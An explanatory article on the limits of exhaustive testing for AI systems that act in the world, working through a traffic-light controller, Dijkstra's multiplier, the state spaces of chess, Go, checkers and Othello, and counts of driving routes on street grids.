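# Why AI systems that act in the real world cannot be tested exhaustively: driving routes, chess, Go and the limits of coverage

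## What exhaustive testing requires

Exhaustive testing means running a system on every input or situation it could meet and checking each result. Engineers can do this for some small devices, but not for most software. An AI system that acts in an open setting, such as a self-driving car, could meet so many more situations than anyone could test that faster computers barely help. NIST's *Autonomous Systems*, a web page that the US national metrology laboratory updated in June 2026, attributes the difficulty to a "vast space of possible input conditions", among them lighting, rain, fog, pedestrians, animals, other vehicles, road markings and signs.

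### A controller with 32 cases

Mead and Conway's 1980 textbook *Introduction to VLSI Systems* contains a traffic-light controller that several universities still use in teaching. In Columbia University's version, a busy highway crosses a farm road, and the highway light stays green unless a sensor detects a car on the farm road. The controller has three binary inputs: the car sensor, a short timeout and a long timeout.

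A state is a complete description of a situation at one moment. The University of Washington's *Example*, a hardware description of the same controller, gives it four states, one for each stage of the cycle. The controller's three binary inputs have eight possible combinations, so there are 4 × 8 = 32 cases. The rules on a companion page from the university specify what should happen in each case.

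| State | The lights should move on when | Input combinations (of 8) that move them on |
|---|---|---|
| Highway green | a car waits on the farm road and the long timeout has passed | 2 |
| Highway yellow | the short timeout has passed | 4 |
| Farm road green | no car remains, or the long timeout has passed | 6 |
| Farm road yellow | the short timeout has passed | 4 |

The table serves as a test oracle, the rule or judge that determines whether the system behaved correctly in a test. A tester can run all 32 cases in seconds by putting the controller into each state, applying each of the eight combinations and comparing the result with the table. The lights should change in 16 cases and stay the same in the other 16.

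Even here, the 32 tests are exhaustive only for the states and inputs that somebody chose to list. The Washington design also has a reset input, and including it doubles the number of tests to 64. The design stores its state in a six-bit register, which can hold 64 patterns, but it uses only four of them. If an electrical fault pushed the register into one of the other 60, the 32 tests would not show what the lights would do. They also don't show whether the sensor detects a motorcycle.

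The same caution applies to coverage, the share of items on a stated list that the tests have exercised. Four tests, one in each state, cover 100% of the controller's states but 12.5% of its 32 cases.

A scenario is a short stretch of traffic used as a test, such as a car arriving on the farm road while the highway light is green. The scenario is logical if its parameters have ranges (the car arrives anywhere from 0 to 60 seconds after the light changed) and concrete once every parameter has a value (it arrives after 12 seconds). A system's decision space is all the sequences of choices it can make in a task and the situations they lead to. The controller can only hold the lights or move them to the next stage of a fixed cycle, whereas a car can steer, brake or accelerate by different amounts many times a minute, and each choice affects what the other road users do next.

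### Two laws of growth

If n parameters describe a situation and each can take k values, there are k^n possible situations. Even small traffic-light controllers show this growth. The one in the University of Pittsburgh's *Intro. to Computer Architecture* has two states and two car sensors, so it has 8 cases. Duke University's *Finite State Machine (cont.)* adds the yellow lights, which doubles the number of states and gives 16 cases. Mead and Conway's design, with a third binary input, has 32. Each addition seems minor but doubles the number of cases to test.

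The number of tests grows faster when each parameter has more values. The last column below assumes five values per parameter and one test per second, day and night.

| Parameters (n) | 2 values each | 5 values each | 10 values each | Time for 5 values each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 3,125 | 100,000 | 52 minutes |
| 10 | 1,024 | 9,765,625 | 10^10 | 113 days |
| 11 | 2,048 | 48,828,125 | 10^11 | 1.5 years |
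| 20 | 1,048,576 | about 9.5 × 10^13 | 10^20 | 3 million years |

Adding an eleventh parameter increases the testing time from 113 days to a year and a half. A laboratory that ran tests a thousand times faster could add only four more five-valued parameters in the same time, because four would multiply the number of tests by 625, and five by 3,125.

The number of sequences grows in the same way. If a system has b choices at each of d steps, there are b^d sequences, and one more step multiplies the total by b. The textbook *The Art of Software Testing* (2004) illustrates this with a program of 10 to 20 statements, consisting of a loop that runs up to 20 times and has five paths through its body. Adding up the possibilities for every number of passes from 1 to 20 gives about 10^14 paths. Testing them all would take about a billion years at five minutes to write, run and check each test, or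 3.2 million years at one test per second. The book notes that decisions in real programs are not all independent, which lowers the number of paths, but real programs are also far larger.

In driving, the number of possible combinations grows with both the number of parameters and the number of moments. If ten parameters with five possible values each describe one moment, there are up to 5^10 combinations for that moment and up to 5^20 for two successive moments. Many of these are physically impossible, since the time of day cannot change from noon to midnight within a second, and an accurate count has to exclude them.

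### What breaks the method

The controller allows exhaustive testing because the tester can write a finite list of inputs, can check whether the output for each one is correct, and can rely on the controller to respond the same way to the same input every time. A car on a public road meets none of these conditions.

Continuous quantities make the list of possible inputs infinite. For example, infinitely many speeds lie between 10 and 11 metres per second. A digital sensor rounds them, which makes the list finite but still long. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022) gives the example of an image of 224 by 224 pixels, or about 50,000 numbers. If each pixel can take 256 grey levels, the number of possible images has more than 120,000 digits.

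Testers therefore try a grid of values and assume that the system behaves similarly in between. According to Liu and Feng, knowing a function of d variables to within an error ε takes on the order of (1/ε)^d evaluations. For six variables, that is about a million runs for an error of 0.1 and about 10^12 for an error of 0.01. The formula assumes that the function is Lipschitz, meaning that there is a fixed limit on how fast its value can change. Software is not always this smooth. *The Art of Software Testing* describes a hypothetical program that classifies triangles correctly except for a stray check that labels the triangle with sides 3842, 3842, 3842 as scalene. A tester who couldn't see inside the program could be sure of finding that error only by trying every input.

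Memory also makes it insufficient to test every input on a list once, because the response now depends on what happened earlier. In the same textbook's example of an airline reservation system, the outcome of a booking depends on the bookings before it, so a full test needs every possible sequence of transactions as well as each individual transaction. The traffic-light controller has memory too, and over ten clock ticks it can receive 8^10, or more than a billion, input sequences. The tester doesn't have to try them all, because the controller's four states hold everything about the past that affects what it does next. Few systems have so little to store. One kilobyte of memory can hold about 10^2,466 different contents, and a self-driving car that tracks a pedestrian who walked behind a parked van has to store much more than a kilobyte from one moment to the next.

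Randomness breaks the condition that behaviour repeats, even when it isn't deliberate. Lampson (2023) notes in *Programming Concurrent Systems* that concurrent programs, in which several processes run at once, are nondeterministic, and that they are now unavoidable because computers have many processors. Two processes of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 different orders, and a passed test covers only the order that occurred. Even repeated tests can miss a failure. If an input triggers a failure once in a thousand runs on average, a hundred runs will all pass about 90% of the time. Repeated runs therefore give the tester only an estimate of the failure rate for that input, whereas testing the controller showed whether it passed or failed.

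Exhaustive testing is hardest in an open-ended world, because nobody can list every situation that could arise. NIST cites a fatal crash of a car in autonomous mode that arose from a rare combination of four factors: a white truck, a brightly lit sky, the truck's height and its angle to the car. If a tester had chosen those four factors and given each two values, 16 tests would have included the fatal combination. The difficulty was knowing to test these four together, out of everything that can vary on a road. Liu and Feng describe the remaining dangerous scenarios as "seemingly endless", even after developers had driven millions of test miles.

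Open-endedness also weakens the test oracle, the means of judging whether a system behaved correctly. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines a test oracle as a partial function from sequences of test activity to true or false, which means it may have no answer for some sequences. A probabilistic oracle returns a number between 0 and 1 instead. The paper compares both with a "ground truth" that always gives the right answer, but which people can know only in the most trivial cases. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct according to the ground truth, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct.

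As an oracle for driving, "no collision" is neither sound nor complete. It is unsound because it accepts a car that ran a red light without hitting anyone, and incomplete because it rejects a car that was properly stopped at a light when another driver hit it from behind. Better rules exist, but a person has to judge the cases they don't cover. Barr and colleagues treat human judgement as the final source of oracle information, and a labour-intensive one. *The Art of Software Testing* warns that testers who have not written down the expected result in advance tend to accept a plausible wrong one.

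### Dijkstra's multiplier

The best-known statement of the limits of testing comes from the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) considers a machine at his university in Eindhoven with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers. Each factor has 2^27 possible values, so there are 2^54 possible multiplications, about 1.8 × 10^16. Each took some tens of microseconds, so trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. In a lecture, *On the reliability of programs*, he repeated the calculation with a different speed, 2^14 multiplications per second, and got 2^40 seconds, or roughly 30,000 years.

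The multiplier will perform only a negligible fraction of its possible multiplications in its lifetime, but Dijkstra argued that all of them must be correct. Nobody knows in advance which ones it will have to perform, and programmers can write "the product" without thinking about particular values only if every product is correct. Testing a sample cannot establish this, because the sample may miss whole classes of critical cases. A tester who treats the circuit as a black box, looking only at inputs and outputs, therefore cannot convincingly demonstrate that it is correct. Such a demonstration has to use the circuit's internal structure. Dijkstra concluded that program testing can be used to show "the presence of bugs, but never to show ...".

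Hardware is now fast enough to run every multiplication in this example. At a billion multiplications per second, one processor would finish all 2^54 in about 208 days, and a few hundred processors would finish within a day. But word lengths have grown too. A multiplier for 64-bit integers has 2^128 possible inputs, which would take about 10^22 years to test at the same rate.

Taken literally, the corollary is too strong. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that a function with a finite set of inputs can be proved correct by trying all of them, as with the traffic-light controller. Dijkstra's contemporaries also objected. At the NATO conference in Rome in October 1969, where Dijkstra made the same remark, Alan Perlis held that a number of well-studied test cases would exhaust the testing problem (*Software Engineering Techniques*, edited by Buxton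 and Randell, 1970). *Toward a theory of test data selection* (Goodenough and Gerhart, 1975) supports that position with a proof that properly structured tests can demonstrate the absence of errors if they meet the paper's definitions of reliability and validity. The paper acknowledges that the theorem's practical value depends on being able to show that a test is reliable.

If an engineer can see from a circuit's structure that it treats all even factors alike, testing one even factor may be enough to cover many. Dijkstra expected such reasoning to reduce the number of tests needed, perhaps to zero. Engineers mostly cannot reason this way about the neural networks in a self-driving car. NIST explains that the networks' behaviour depends on connections formed from large volumes of data rather than on the logic and decisions of conventional code. An engineer therefore has few branches to read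 and little reason to conclude that one case represents another. NIST calls the assurance of such systems an unsolved problem.

### Acting well, testing everything and proving

A system can still act well in a space too large to test. Eindhoven's multiplier could be correct even though nobody would ever try most of its inputs. Chess programs beat the best human players, though nobody has examined more than a tiny fraction of the possible positions. Human drivers handle junctions they have never seen. Good performance in a huge space requires behaviour that carries over from familiar cases to new ones, so the size of the space does not show that a machine cannot drive.

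A car that drives well for a year has shown only how it behaves in the situations it met that year. Treating that record as a complete test is the opposite mistake. Exhaustive testing would require the finite list, the oracle and the repeatable behaviour, and driving has none of them.

A proof can cover infinitely many cases without running any of them, but only for the property its author specified and the model of the system they used. *The Art of Software Testing* mentions a programmer who was supposed to write an ascending sort routine and wrote a descending one by mistake. A proof that this routine never loses an item would be valid for every list, but the routine would still sort them in the wrong order.

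## The size of chess and Go, and which games have been searched completely

Chess and Go are the usual examples of a large decision space, and nobody has searched either completely. Researchers have solved smaller games, including checkers and, according to a 2023 paper, Othello. Even to solve these games, the computers examined only a tiny fraction of the possible positions.

### Shannon's 10^120

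The best-known estimate of the number of possible chess games comes from the mathematician Claude Shannon, in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950). He started from records of master games, in which a player typically has about 30 legal moves. A move by White and a reply by Black therefore give about 30 × 30 = 900 possibilities, which he rounded to 10^3. A typical game lasts about 40 such pairs of moves before one player resigns, so there are about (10^3)^40 = 10^120 games. Shannon wrote that a machine examining one game per microsecond would need over 10^90 years to choose its first move, but 10^120 microseconds is actually about 3 × 10^106 years.

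Shannon's number is an estimate of the game-tree size, the number of different sequences of moves. It depends heavily on how many possible moves are counted at each turn. If each player considers only three sensible moves per turn, 80 turns give 3^80 sequences, or about 10^38.

A game's state-space size is the number of different positions that can be reached. It is much smaller than the number of possible games, because many sequences of moves lead to the same position. In chess, after five moves by each player, there are about 69 trillion possible games but only 85 billion positions.

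Shannon also estimated the number of positions. He counted the ways to place all 32 pieces on 64 squares, treating identical pieces as interchangeable, and got 64!/(32! (8!)^2 (2!)^6), or roughly 10^43. This formula overcounts by including boards with pawns on the first rank, where they can never stand, and undercounts by omitting every position that follows a capture.

The computer scientist John Tromp and his collaborators got a better figure by sampling. They drew two million positions at random from a numbered list of 8.7 × 10^45 candidates, and for each one they either found a game that reaches it or proved that none exists. They estimated that about 4.8 × 10^44 positions are legal, with a 95% margin of about 0.03 × 10^44 either way (Tromp, *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 × 10^44*). That margin is consistent with the sample size. About 5.5% of the candidates are legal,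 so two million draws should include about 110,000 legal positions, enough to estimate the share to within 0.6% of its value.

Any such count depends on what a state includes. Shannon's definition of a position covers where the pieces are, the side to move, the right to castle, the last move and the number of moves since the last capture or pawn move. Only the first of these is visible on the board. The move count matters because a player can claim a draw after 50 moves by each player without a capture or pawn move, and including it could multiply the number of states by up to 100.

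### Counting Go positions without listing them

Go players place black and white stones on the 361 points of a 19 × 19 grid. Each point is empty, black or white, so there are 3^361 arrangements, or about 1.7 × 10^172. An arrangement is legal if every connected group of stones of one colour touches at least one empty point. On a 2 × 2 board, 57 of the 81 arrangements are legal.

Listing arrangements and checking each one soon becomes impractical. As of 1994, the largest board with a published count from this method was 4 × 5, and a 6 × 6 board would have taken more than 10,000 times as long as a 5 × 5 one. *Combinatorics of Go* (Tromp and Farnebäck, 2016) describes a method that fills the board one point at a time and stores only what affects the points still to be filled. It records the colours along the edge of the filled area, which of the stones there have a liberty, and which of those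 without one are connected. Partly filled boards that match on all this have the same legal completions, so the program can group them into one class and store only the number of boards in it.

For example, on a board one point high, each partly filled row belongs to one of three classes, depending on whether its last point is empty, a stone with a liberty, or a stone that still needs one.

| Points filled | Last point empty | Last stone has a liberty | Last stone needs a liberty | Legal rows | All rows |
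|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| 3 | 7 | 8 | 4 | 15 | 27 |
| 4 | 19 | 22 | 12 | 41 | 81 |

Each line of the table is calculated from the one above it. An empty point can follow anything, so its new count is the sum of the three old ones (7 + 8 + 4 = 19). A stone of either colour has a liberty if it follows an empty point or a stone of its own colour that has a liberty (2 × 7 + 8 = 22). It lacks a liberty if it follows an opposing stone that has one or a stone of its own colour that lacks one (8 + 4 = 12). A row is legal if it ends in an empty point or a stone with a liberty. Repeating these sums up to ten points gives 18,413 legal rows out of 59,049, without writing out any of them.

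For the full board, the program takes 361 steps and handles at most about 3.6 × 10^11 classes at each. *The Number of Legal Go Positions* (Tromp, 2016) gives the exact number of legal positions, a 171-digit number of about 2.08 × 10^170. About 1.2% of all arrangements are legal. The computation took more than 250,000 processor-hours. It was feasible because the work grows exponentially with the width of the board rather than with the number of points.

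The result is only a count of positions and does not show which player is winning in any of them. Likewise, a tester who counts situations this way still has not checked how a system behaves in them.

The 2 × 2 Go board has only 57 positions but allows 386,356,909,593 games, because play can visit the positions in so many orders without repeating one. Nobody has an exact count for the 19 × 19 board, but Tromp and Farnebäck prove that the number of games lies between 10^(10^48) and 10^(10^171), so even the lower bound has more digits than chess has positions.

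### How checkers and Othello were solved

Solving a game means determining its result when neither player makes a mistake. A weak solution also provides a strategy that achieves this result from the starting position. A strong solution gives the correct result for every position that can arise, so it is the closest equivalent to exhaustive testing.

Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 positions. After 18 years of work, Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues announced in *Checkers Is Solved* (2007) that they had weakly solved the game, which is a draw with perfect play. Their computers worked backwards from finished games to find the result of all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces. They then searched forward from the opening, examining roughly 10^14 positions to connect the start of the game to those results. Captures are compulsory, so lines of play soon get down to ten pieces. Together, the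 two searches covered about one position in four million.

Pruning let the team that solved checkers do so without searching every position. To show that a move by Black does not win, a program needs to find only one reply that saves White, and it can skip White's other replies. Alpha-beta search, the standard method in game programs, applies this reasoning throughout the game tree. With b moves per turn and d turns, a full search reaches about b^d positions, but alpha-beta needs only about b^(d/2) in the best case. For 30 moves per turn and eight turns, that reduces 656 billion positions to 810,000. In checkers, the team had to solve only 19 of the roughly 300 possible three-move openings. More than 100 of the others were duplicates, and the team used alpha-beta search to show that the remainder could not change the result.

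Othello is much larger, with about 10^28 positions and 10^58 games. *Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) claims a weak solution, in which perfect play also ends in a draw. Takizawa first selected 2,587 positions with 50 empty squares whose predicted results, if correct, would be enough to settle the starting position. To prove those predictions, his program solved about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares, searching 1.5 × 10^18 positions in all. At the reported speed, that search would take a single 3 GHz processor core about 1,300 years.

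The claim comes from one author, who published the code and raw outputs so that others could check them. Takizawa acknowledges that hardware faults could have caused errors but considers them very unlikely to change the result. The program never loses from the starting position, but it may fail to take advantage of an opponent's blunder.

Much of the search went into positions where one player seemed clearly ahead. Some of these took unusually long to search, possibly because the Othello program misjudged positions that rarely occur in real games. Takizawa concluded that a proof could not skip positions just because the program's estimate strongly favored one player. Testers who skip cases that look safe similarly risk missing failures.

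### Chess endgames, up to eight pieces

Nobody has solved chess from the starting position, but endgame tables provide a strong solution for positions with few pieces left. Programs build them backwards from checkmate, working out which positions lead to a forced win. The tables are complete for up to seven pieces, counting both kings. According to *7 piece syzygy tablebases are complete*, an announcement by the free chess site Lichess, generating the seven-piece set took five months on two machines, one with 384 processor threads and more than a terabyte of memory.

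There are about 4.2 × 10^14 legal chess positions with seven pieces and 3.8 × 10^16 with eight, about 90 times as many. In February 2026, Lichess published a partial eight-piece set of 5.0 × 10^14 positions that takes up 63 tebibytes. Lichess' *Op1* explains that the set covers positions in which a white and a black pawn face each other on the same file. Neither pawn can promote before a capture. Captures lead to the existing seven-piece tables and all other moves stay within the set, so its builders could compute it without the other eight-piece positions.

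The partial set contains only 1.3% of all eight-piece positions, but about half of the eight-piece endings that people reach in games. A test suite's coverage can likewise be very different depending on whether the tester counts all possible situations equally or weights them by how often they occur.

Lichess describes full eight-piece tables as "not on the horizon". In the forum thread *Tablebase suggestion* (Nordlandia, 2026), a programmer who posts as syzygy calculated that the largest tables without pawns would need at least 37.2 terabytes of shared memory at one byte per position. In *disk-based 8-piece TB generator*, syzygy has since released a program that could in principle build the tables on ordinary hardware, but does not expect anyone to finish them before the end of 2030.

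| Game | Positions | Positions searched or stored | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 4.5 × 10^12 | All | Strong solution |
| Checkers | 5 × 10^20 | About 1.4 × 10^14 | Weak solution |
| Othello | About 10^28 | 1.5 × 10^18 | Weak solution claimed in 2023 |
| Chess | About 4.8 × 10^44 | About 10^15 in endgame tables | Unsolved |
| Go (19 × 19) | 2.1 × 10^170 | A negligible share | Unsolved |

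Checking every position is therefore practical up to roughly 10^15 positions, and pruning has made it possible to solve Othello, which has about 10^28. For both checkers and Othello, the number of positions searched was close to the total raised to the power of two-thirds. If the same held for chess, the search would cover about 10^30 positions, hundreds of billions of times as many as for Othello. Two games are weak evidence for such a rule, and Takizawa suggests that solving chess may require theoretical breakthroughs as well as faster computers.

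### Atoms in the universe, and why size is not difficulty

The common claim that chess has more possibilities than the observable universe has atoms (about 10^80) is true of games, which Shannon estimated at 10^120, but not of positions. Chess has fewer legal positions than the Earth has atoms (about 10^50). For Go, the claim is true of positions too, since there are about 10^90 times as many legal positions as atoms in the observable universe.

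The comparison is a poor guide to what people can test. No complete table exists for eight-piece chess endings, although there are only 3.8 × 10^16 of them. A list of 59 different numbers can be arranged in more than 10^80 orders, yet a programmer can prove that a short sorting routine works for all of them.

Some very large games are also easy. In Nim, two players take turns removing matches from one of several piles, and whoever takes the last match wins. In the rule Shannon describes for perfect play, a player writes the pile sizes in binary, one below the other, and counts the ones in each column. If every count is even, the player about to move will lose against correct play. With 100 piles of up to 1,023 matches each, Nim has about 10^301 positions, far more than Go, but a machine can still play it perfectly with simple arithmetic.

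Go-Moku, in which players try to get five stones in a row, also has a larger search space than chess. A 15 × 15 board has up to 3^225 arrangements, or about 10^107, but researchers have found a winning strategy for the first player. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore distinguish the size of a game's search space from the difficulty of choosing good moves, which they rate as low in Go-Moku and high in checkers.

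Go is hard on both measures, but programs still play it at a superhuman level. They use neural networks trained on large numbers of games to suggest promising moves and estimate who is ahead, and they search only a small part of the tree. Shannon had proposed a simple way to estimate who is ahead in chess, scoring a queen as 9, a rook as 5, a bishop or knight as 3 and a pawn as 1. He warned that such principles have only "a kind of statistical validity" and that particular positions can contradict them. Modern Go programs' estimates are also usually right but wrong in some positions, and people have beaten these programs with unusual play.

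### From board games to the street

Shannon chose chess partly because its moves and its goal are sharply defined. An AI system is easier to test on chess or Go than on a street, for several reasons.

| Advantage for the tester | Chess or Go | A street |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Every legal move is on a finite list | Road users break the rules, and the rules vary by place |
| Full information | Both players see the whole board | A parked van can hide a child |
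| Alternating turns | One player waits while the other moves | Everyone moves at the same time |
| A perfect simulator | A program can reproduce the game exactly | A simulator only approximates tyres, sensors and people |
| An undisputed result | Win, loss or draw | People can disagree about whether a manoeuvre was safe |

Two video games that AI developers took up in the late 2010s lie between these extremes. In StarCraft II, players build armies and fight over a map they can only partly see. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals and colleagues, 2019) reports about 10^26 possible choices at each step, and a game runs to thousands of steps. A thousand steps would give 10^26,000 sequences of choices.

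Dota 2 is a battle between two teams of five characters. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner et al., 2019) describes a system that had between 8,000 and 80,000 choices per step, depending on the character, and played about 20,000 steps per game. One character therefore has between 10^78,000 and 10^98,000 possible sequences of choices. Both figures overstate the real variety, because many choices differ only in sending a character to a slightly different spot.

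These programs were competing with the best human players by 2019, even though the games have hidden information and no turns. But the games had fixed rules and a clear winner, and the game itself was a perfect simulator, so a program could practise on the real task as often as its developers could afford. A self-driving car has to practise either on public roads, where its mistakes can injure people, or in a simulator that differs from real roads.

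## Counting driving routes and traffic situations

A route through a city is a sequence of choices, like a game of chess, and mathematicians can count the routes on a simplified street map exactly. As the map grows, the totals soon exceed those for chess and Go. These totals are a poor measure of how hard driving is to test, because most of the routes are absurd detours and the totals don't include other traffic.

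### Routes across a street grid

Suppose a city has a square grid of streets, and a car has to travel from one corner to the opposite one. If the grid is 6 by 6 blocks, the shortest routes are 12 blocks long, with six blocks east and six north in any order. There are 12!/(6! × 6!) = 924 such routes. On a grid of 10 by 10 blocks, there are 184,756 shortest routes.

A simple route visits no junction twice, but it may double back to the west or south. A single block has two simple routes around it, a 2 by 2 grid has 12 and a 3 by 3 grid has 184. A 6 by 6 grid has 575,780,564, and a 10 by 10 grid has about 1.6 × 10^24. At one simulated route per second, testing them all would take 18 years for the 6 by 6 grid and about 5 × 10^16 years for the 10 by 10 grid.

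These counts come from sequence *A007764* in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. John Van Rosendale had extended them to grids of 11 by 11 blocks by 1981, Donald Knuth added 12 by 12 in 1995, and Hiroaki Iwashita reached 26 by 26 in 2013.

The number grows so fast because every block lies either to the left or to the right of the route. A list of each block's side is enough to reconstruct the route, so an n by n grid has at most 2^(n²) simple routes. Many lists don't correspond to a valid route, and Bousquet-Mélou, Guttmann and Jensen proved in *Self-avoiding walks crossing a square* that the base is between 1.628 and 1.782 rather than 2. Guttmann and Jensen (2022) estimated it at 1.7445498 in *Self-avoiding walks and polygons crossing a domain* and conjectured that the number of routes is close to 1.7445498^(n² − 0.04354n + 0.5624) for large grids. For 13 by 13 blocks, this formula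 is within half a percent of the exact count.

| Blocks | Junctions | Shortest routes | Simple routes | Source of the last figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 | 49 | 924 | 575,780,564 | Exact count |
| 10 × 10 | 121 | 184,756 | 1.6 × 10^24 | Exact count |
| 13 × 13 | 196 | 10,400,600 | 6.9 × 10^40 | Exact count |
| 14 × 14 | 225 | 40,116,600 | 2.3 × 10^47 | Arithmetic from the formula |
| 23 × 23 | 576 | 8.2 × 10^12 | 5.6 × 10^127 | Arithmetic from the formula |
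| 26 × 26 | 729 | 5.0 × 10^14 | 1.7 × 10^163 | Arithmetic from the formula |
| 27 × 27 | 784 | 1.9 × 10^15 | 1.1 × 10^176 | Arithmetic from the formula |

The smallest grid with more simple routes than chess has legal positions (4.8 × 10^44) is 14 by 14. For Go, which has 2.1 × 10^170 legal positions, the smallest such grid is 27 by 27.

Comparing routes with board positions makes the street grid look more complex relative to the games than it is, because a route is a sequence of moves and so corresponds to a whole game. The number of routes exceeds Shannon's estimate of 10^120 chess games on a grid of 23 by 23 blocks. To exceed even the lower bound on the number of Go games, 10^(10^48), the grid would need about 2 × 10^24 blocks on each side. If the state is only the car's location, the 27 by 27 grid has 784 states, one for each junction.

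### Most routes are absurd

Hardly anyone would drive most of these routes. Dickau's *All Self-Avoiding Paths Through a Lattice* sorts the 184 routes on the 3 by 3 grid by length. Only 20 have the minimum length of six blocks, and 80 are at least twice as long. On the 6 by 6 grid, the longest routes cover 48 blocks and pass through every junction to reach a destination 12 blocks away.

In *Interval-Memoized Backtracking on ZDDs for Fast Enumeration of All Lower Cost Solutions* (2022), Minato, Banbara and colleagues measured how few routes are reasonable. They gave each street in two grids a random cost between 1,000 and 1,999 and counted the simple routes below various cost limits. They made the same counts for journeys from Washington State to Maine on a map of 48 US states, using the miles between state capitals as the cost.

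| Cost limit | 6 × 6 grid | 7 × 7 grid | US map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% above the cheapest | 44 | 116 | 2,117 |
| 20% above | 447 | 1,698 | 60,197 |
| 50% above | 9,290 | 64,727 | 6,883,565 |
| Twice the cheapest | 340,703 | 4,672,914 | 708,403,649 |
| No limit | 575,780,564 | 789,360,053,252 | 483,366,193,920 |

On the 6 by 6 grid, over 99.9% of the simple routes cost more than twice as much as the cheapest one. A tester could simulate all 447 routes within 20% of the cheapest in an afternoon.

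The number of reasonable routes also grows with the map, though far more slowly. Adding one street in each direction multiplied the total number of routes by about 1,400, but the number at most 20% longer than the shortest by only about four. On a grid where all blocks are equally long, a formula in OEIS's *A257888* gives the number of routes that are two blocks longer than the shortest. Together with the shortest routes, there are 6,864 on a grid of 6 by 6 blocks and about 9 × 10^16 on one of 27 by 27, where two extra blocks lengthen the trip by only 4%. Many of the routes on the larger grid differ only in the order of a few turns.

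Drivers and passengers have preferences and do not always take the shortest route, so testing only that route would be too narrow. *Scalable Probabilistic Routes* (Yang, Liang and Meel, 2023) therefore excludes routes by shape instead of length, ruling out any that contain a detour. A route contains a detour if it includes some junction and at least three of that junction's neighbours. On a 2 by 2 grid, this rule eliminates six of the 12 simple routes and leaves the six shortest.

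Real cities have many more junctions than these grids. The OpenStreetMap data in *Routing Directions* (2013) has 25,321 intersections for Berlin and 108,156 for Athens. These counts alone don't give the number of routes, because rivers, dead ends and one-way streets rule many out.

*AlphaTransit* (2026), a paper on designing bus routes, estimates the number of possible routes in a network of the city of Bloomington with 143 nodes and 243 connections. Each node has 3.40 connections on average, so a bus has about 3.40 choices for its first step and 2.40 for each later one, because it can't return to the node it has just left. For routes of 13 steps from any starting point, the estimate is 143 × 3.40 × 2.40^12, or about 18 million. From one fixed starting point it would be about 124,000. The estimate includes some routes that revisit an earlier node and, unlike the corner-to-corner counts, leaves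 the destination open.

### Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm

A navigation system can find the best route without trying every route. Edsger Dijkstra published the standard method in 1959. The method records the shortest time found so far from the start to each junction. At each step, it takes the unfinished junction with the smallest time, marks it as finished, and checks whether going through it gives a quicker way to any neighbouring junction.

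Suppose a car has to get from A to E on a network with seven two-way streets. The driving times in minutes are A–B 4, A–C 2, B–C 1, B–D 5, C–D 8, C–E 10 and D–E 2.

| Junction finished | Best time to B | Best time to C | Best time to D | Best time to E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (0 minutes) | 4 | 2 | unknown | unknown |
| C (2 minutes) | 3 | finished | 10 | 12 |
| B (3 minutes) | finished | finished | 8 | 12 |
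| D (8 minutes) | finished | finished | finished | 10 |
| E (10 minutes) | finished | finished | finished | finished |

The quickest route is A–C–B–D–E, which takes 10 minutes. When the algorithm finishes a junction, there is no quicker way to it, because any other way would have to pass through an unfinished junction that is at least as far from the start. Once the algorithm has found a three-minute way to B, it can discard the four-minute direct street from A and every route that begins with it.

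The algorithm finishes each junction once and checks each street at most twice, once from each end. On the 27 by 27 grid, it finishes 784 junctions and makes at most about 3,000 checks, although the grid has 10^176 simple routes. As in Nim, a simple rule covers all the possibilities. The proof that the rule works assumes that no street has a negative driving time, and it does not show whether the times on the map are right.

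### Why counting routes is harder

The same small network has seven simple routes from A to E. Counting them takes more information than finding the quickest, because where the car can go next depends on where it has already been. A car at D can still go through C if it came by A–B–D, but not if it has already passed through C. Dijkstra's algorithm needs only one number per junction, whereas a straightforward exact count has to track which set of junctions the car has already visited. A network of 49 junctions has up to 2^49 such sets, about 5.6 × 10^14.

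Leslie Valiant proved in 1979 that counting the simple routes between two points, meaning those that repeat no junction, is #P-complete. The class #P contains problems of counting solutions that a computer can check quickly, as it can with a proposed route. The #P-complete problems are the hardest in the class. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. A polynomial-time algorithm for any #P-complete problem would give one for every problem in #P. Nobody has found such an algorithm, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

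The ban on repeated junctions makes the problem hard. Chehreghani (2022) notes in *Effectively Counting s-t Simple Paths in Directed Graphs* that polynomial-time methods exist for counting routes of a given length that may revisit junctions, and for counting shortest routes. In both cases, a program can find the number of ways to reach each junction by adding up counts for neighbouring junctions. Qiu, Wen and colleagues, in *Efficient Shortest Path Counting on Large Road Networks*, develop faster ways to count shortest routes on large road maps.

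Limiting the length of routes doesn't remove the difficulty for networks in general, according to *A General Purpose Algorithm for Counting Simple Cycles and Simple Paths* (Giscard, Kriege and Wilson, 2016). But it helps on street maps, where only a few streets meet at each junction. If at most four streets meet at each junction, there are at most 4 × 3^11 = 708,588 simple routes of 12 blocks from a given start, which a computer can list. For 48 blocks, the bound is about 10^23.

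### Counting without listing

Valiant's result concerns networks in general, and routes on particular maps can be much easier to count. With decision diagrams, a program can often count routes without listing them. It goes through the streets in a fixed order and decides for each whether the route uses it. If two sets of earlier decisions allow the same completions, the program stores those completions only once. Tromp and Farnebäck's method for counting Go positions saved work in a similar way.

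In the five-junction network, for example, the program can first decide which of the five streets that do not touch E to use. This leaves seven valid combinations. Four bring the car to D, where it needs only the street D–E, and three bring it to C, where it needs only C–E, so the diagram stores two endings instead of seven. To get the total, the program works backward through the diagram, adding at each point the number of routes that use the next street and the number that don't.

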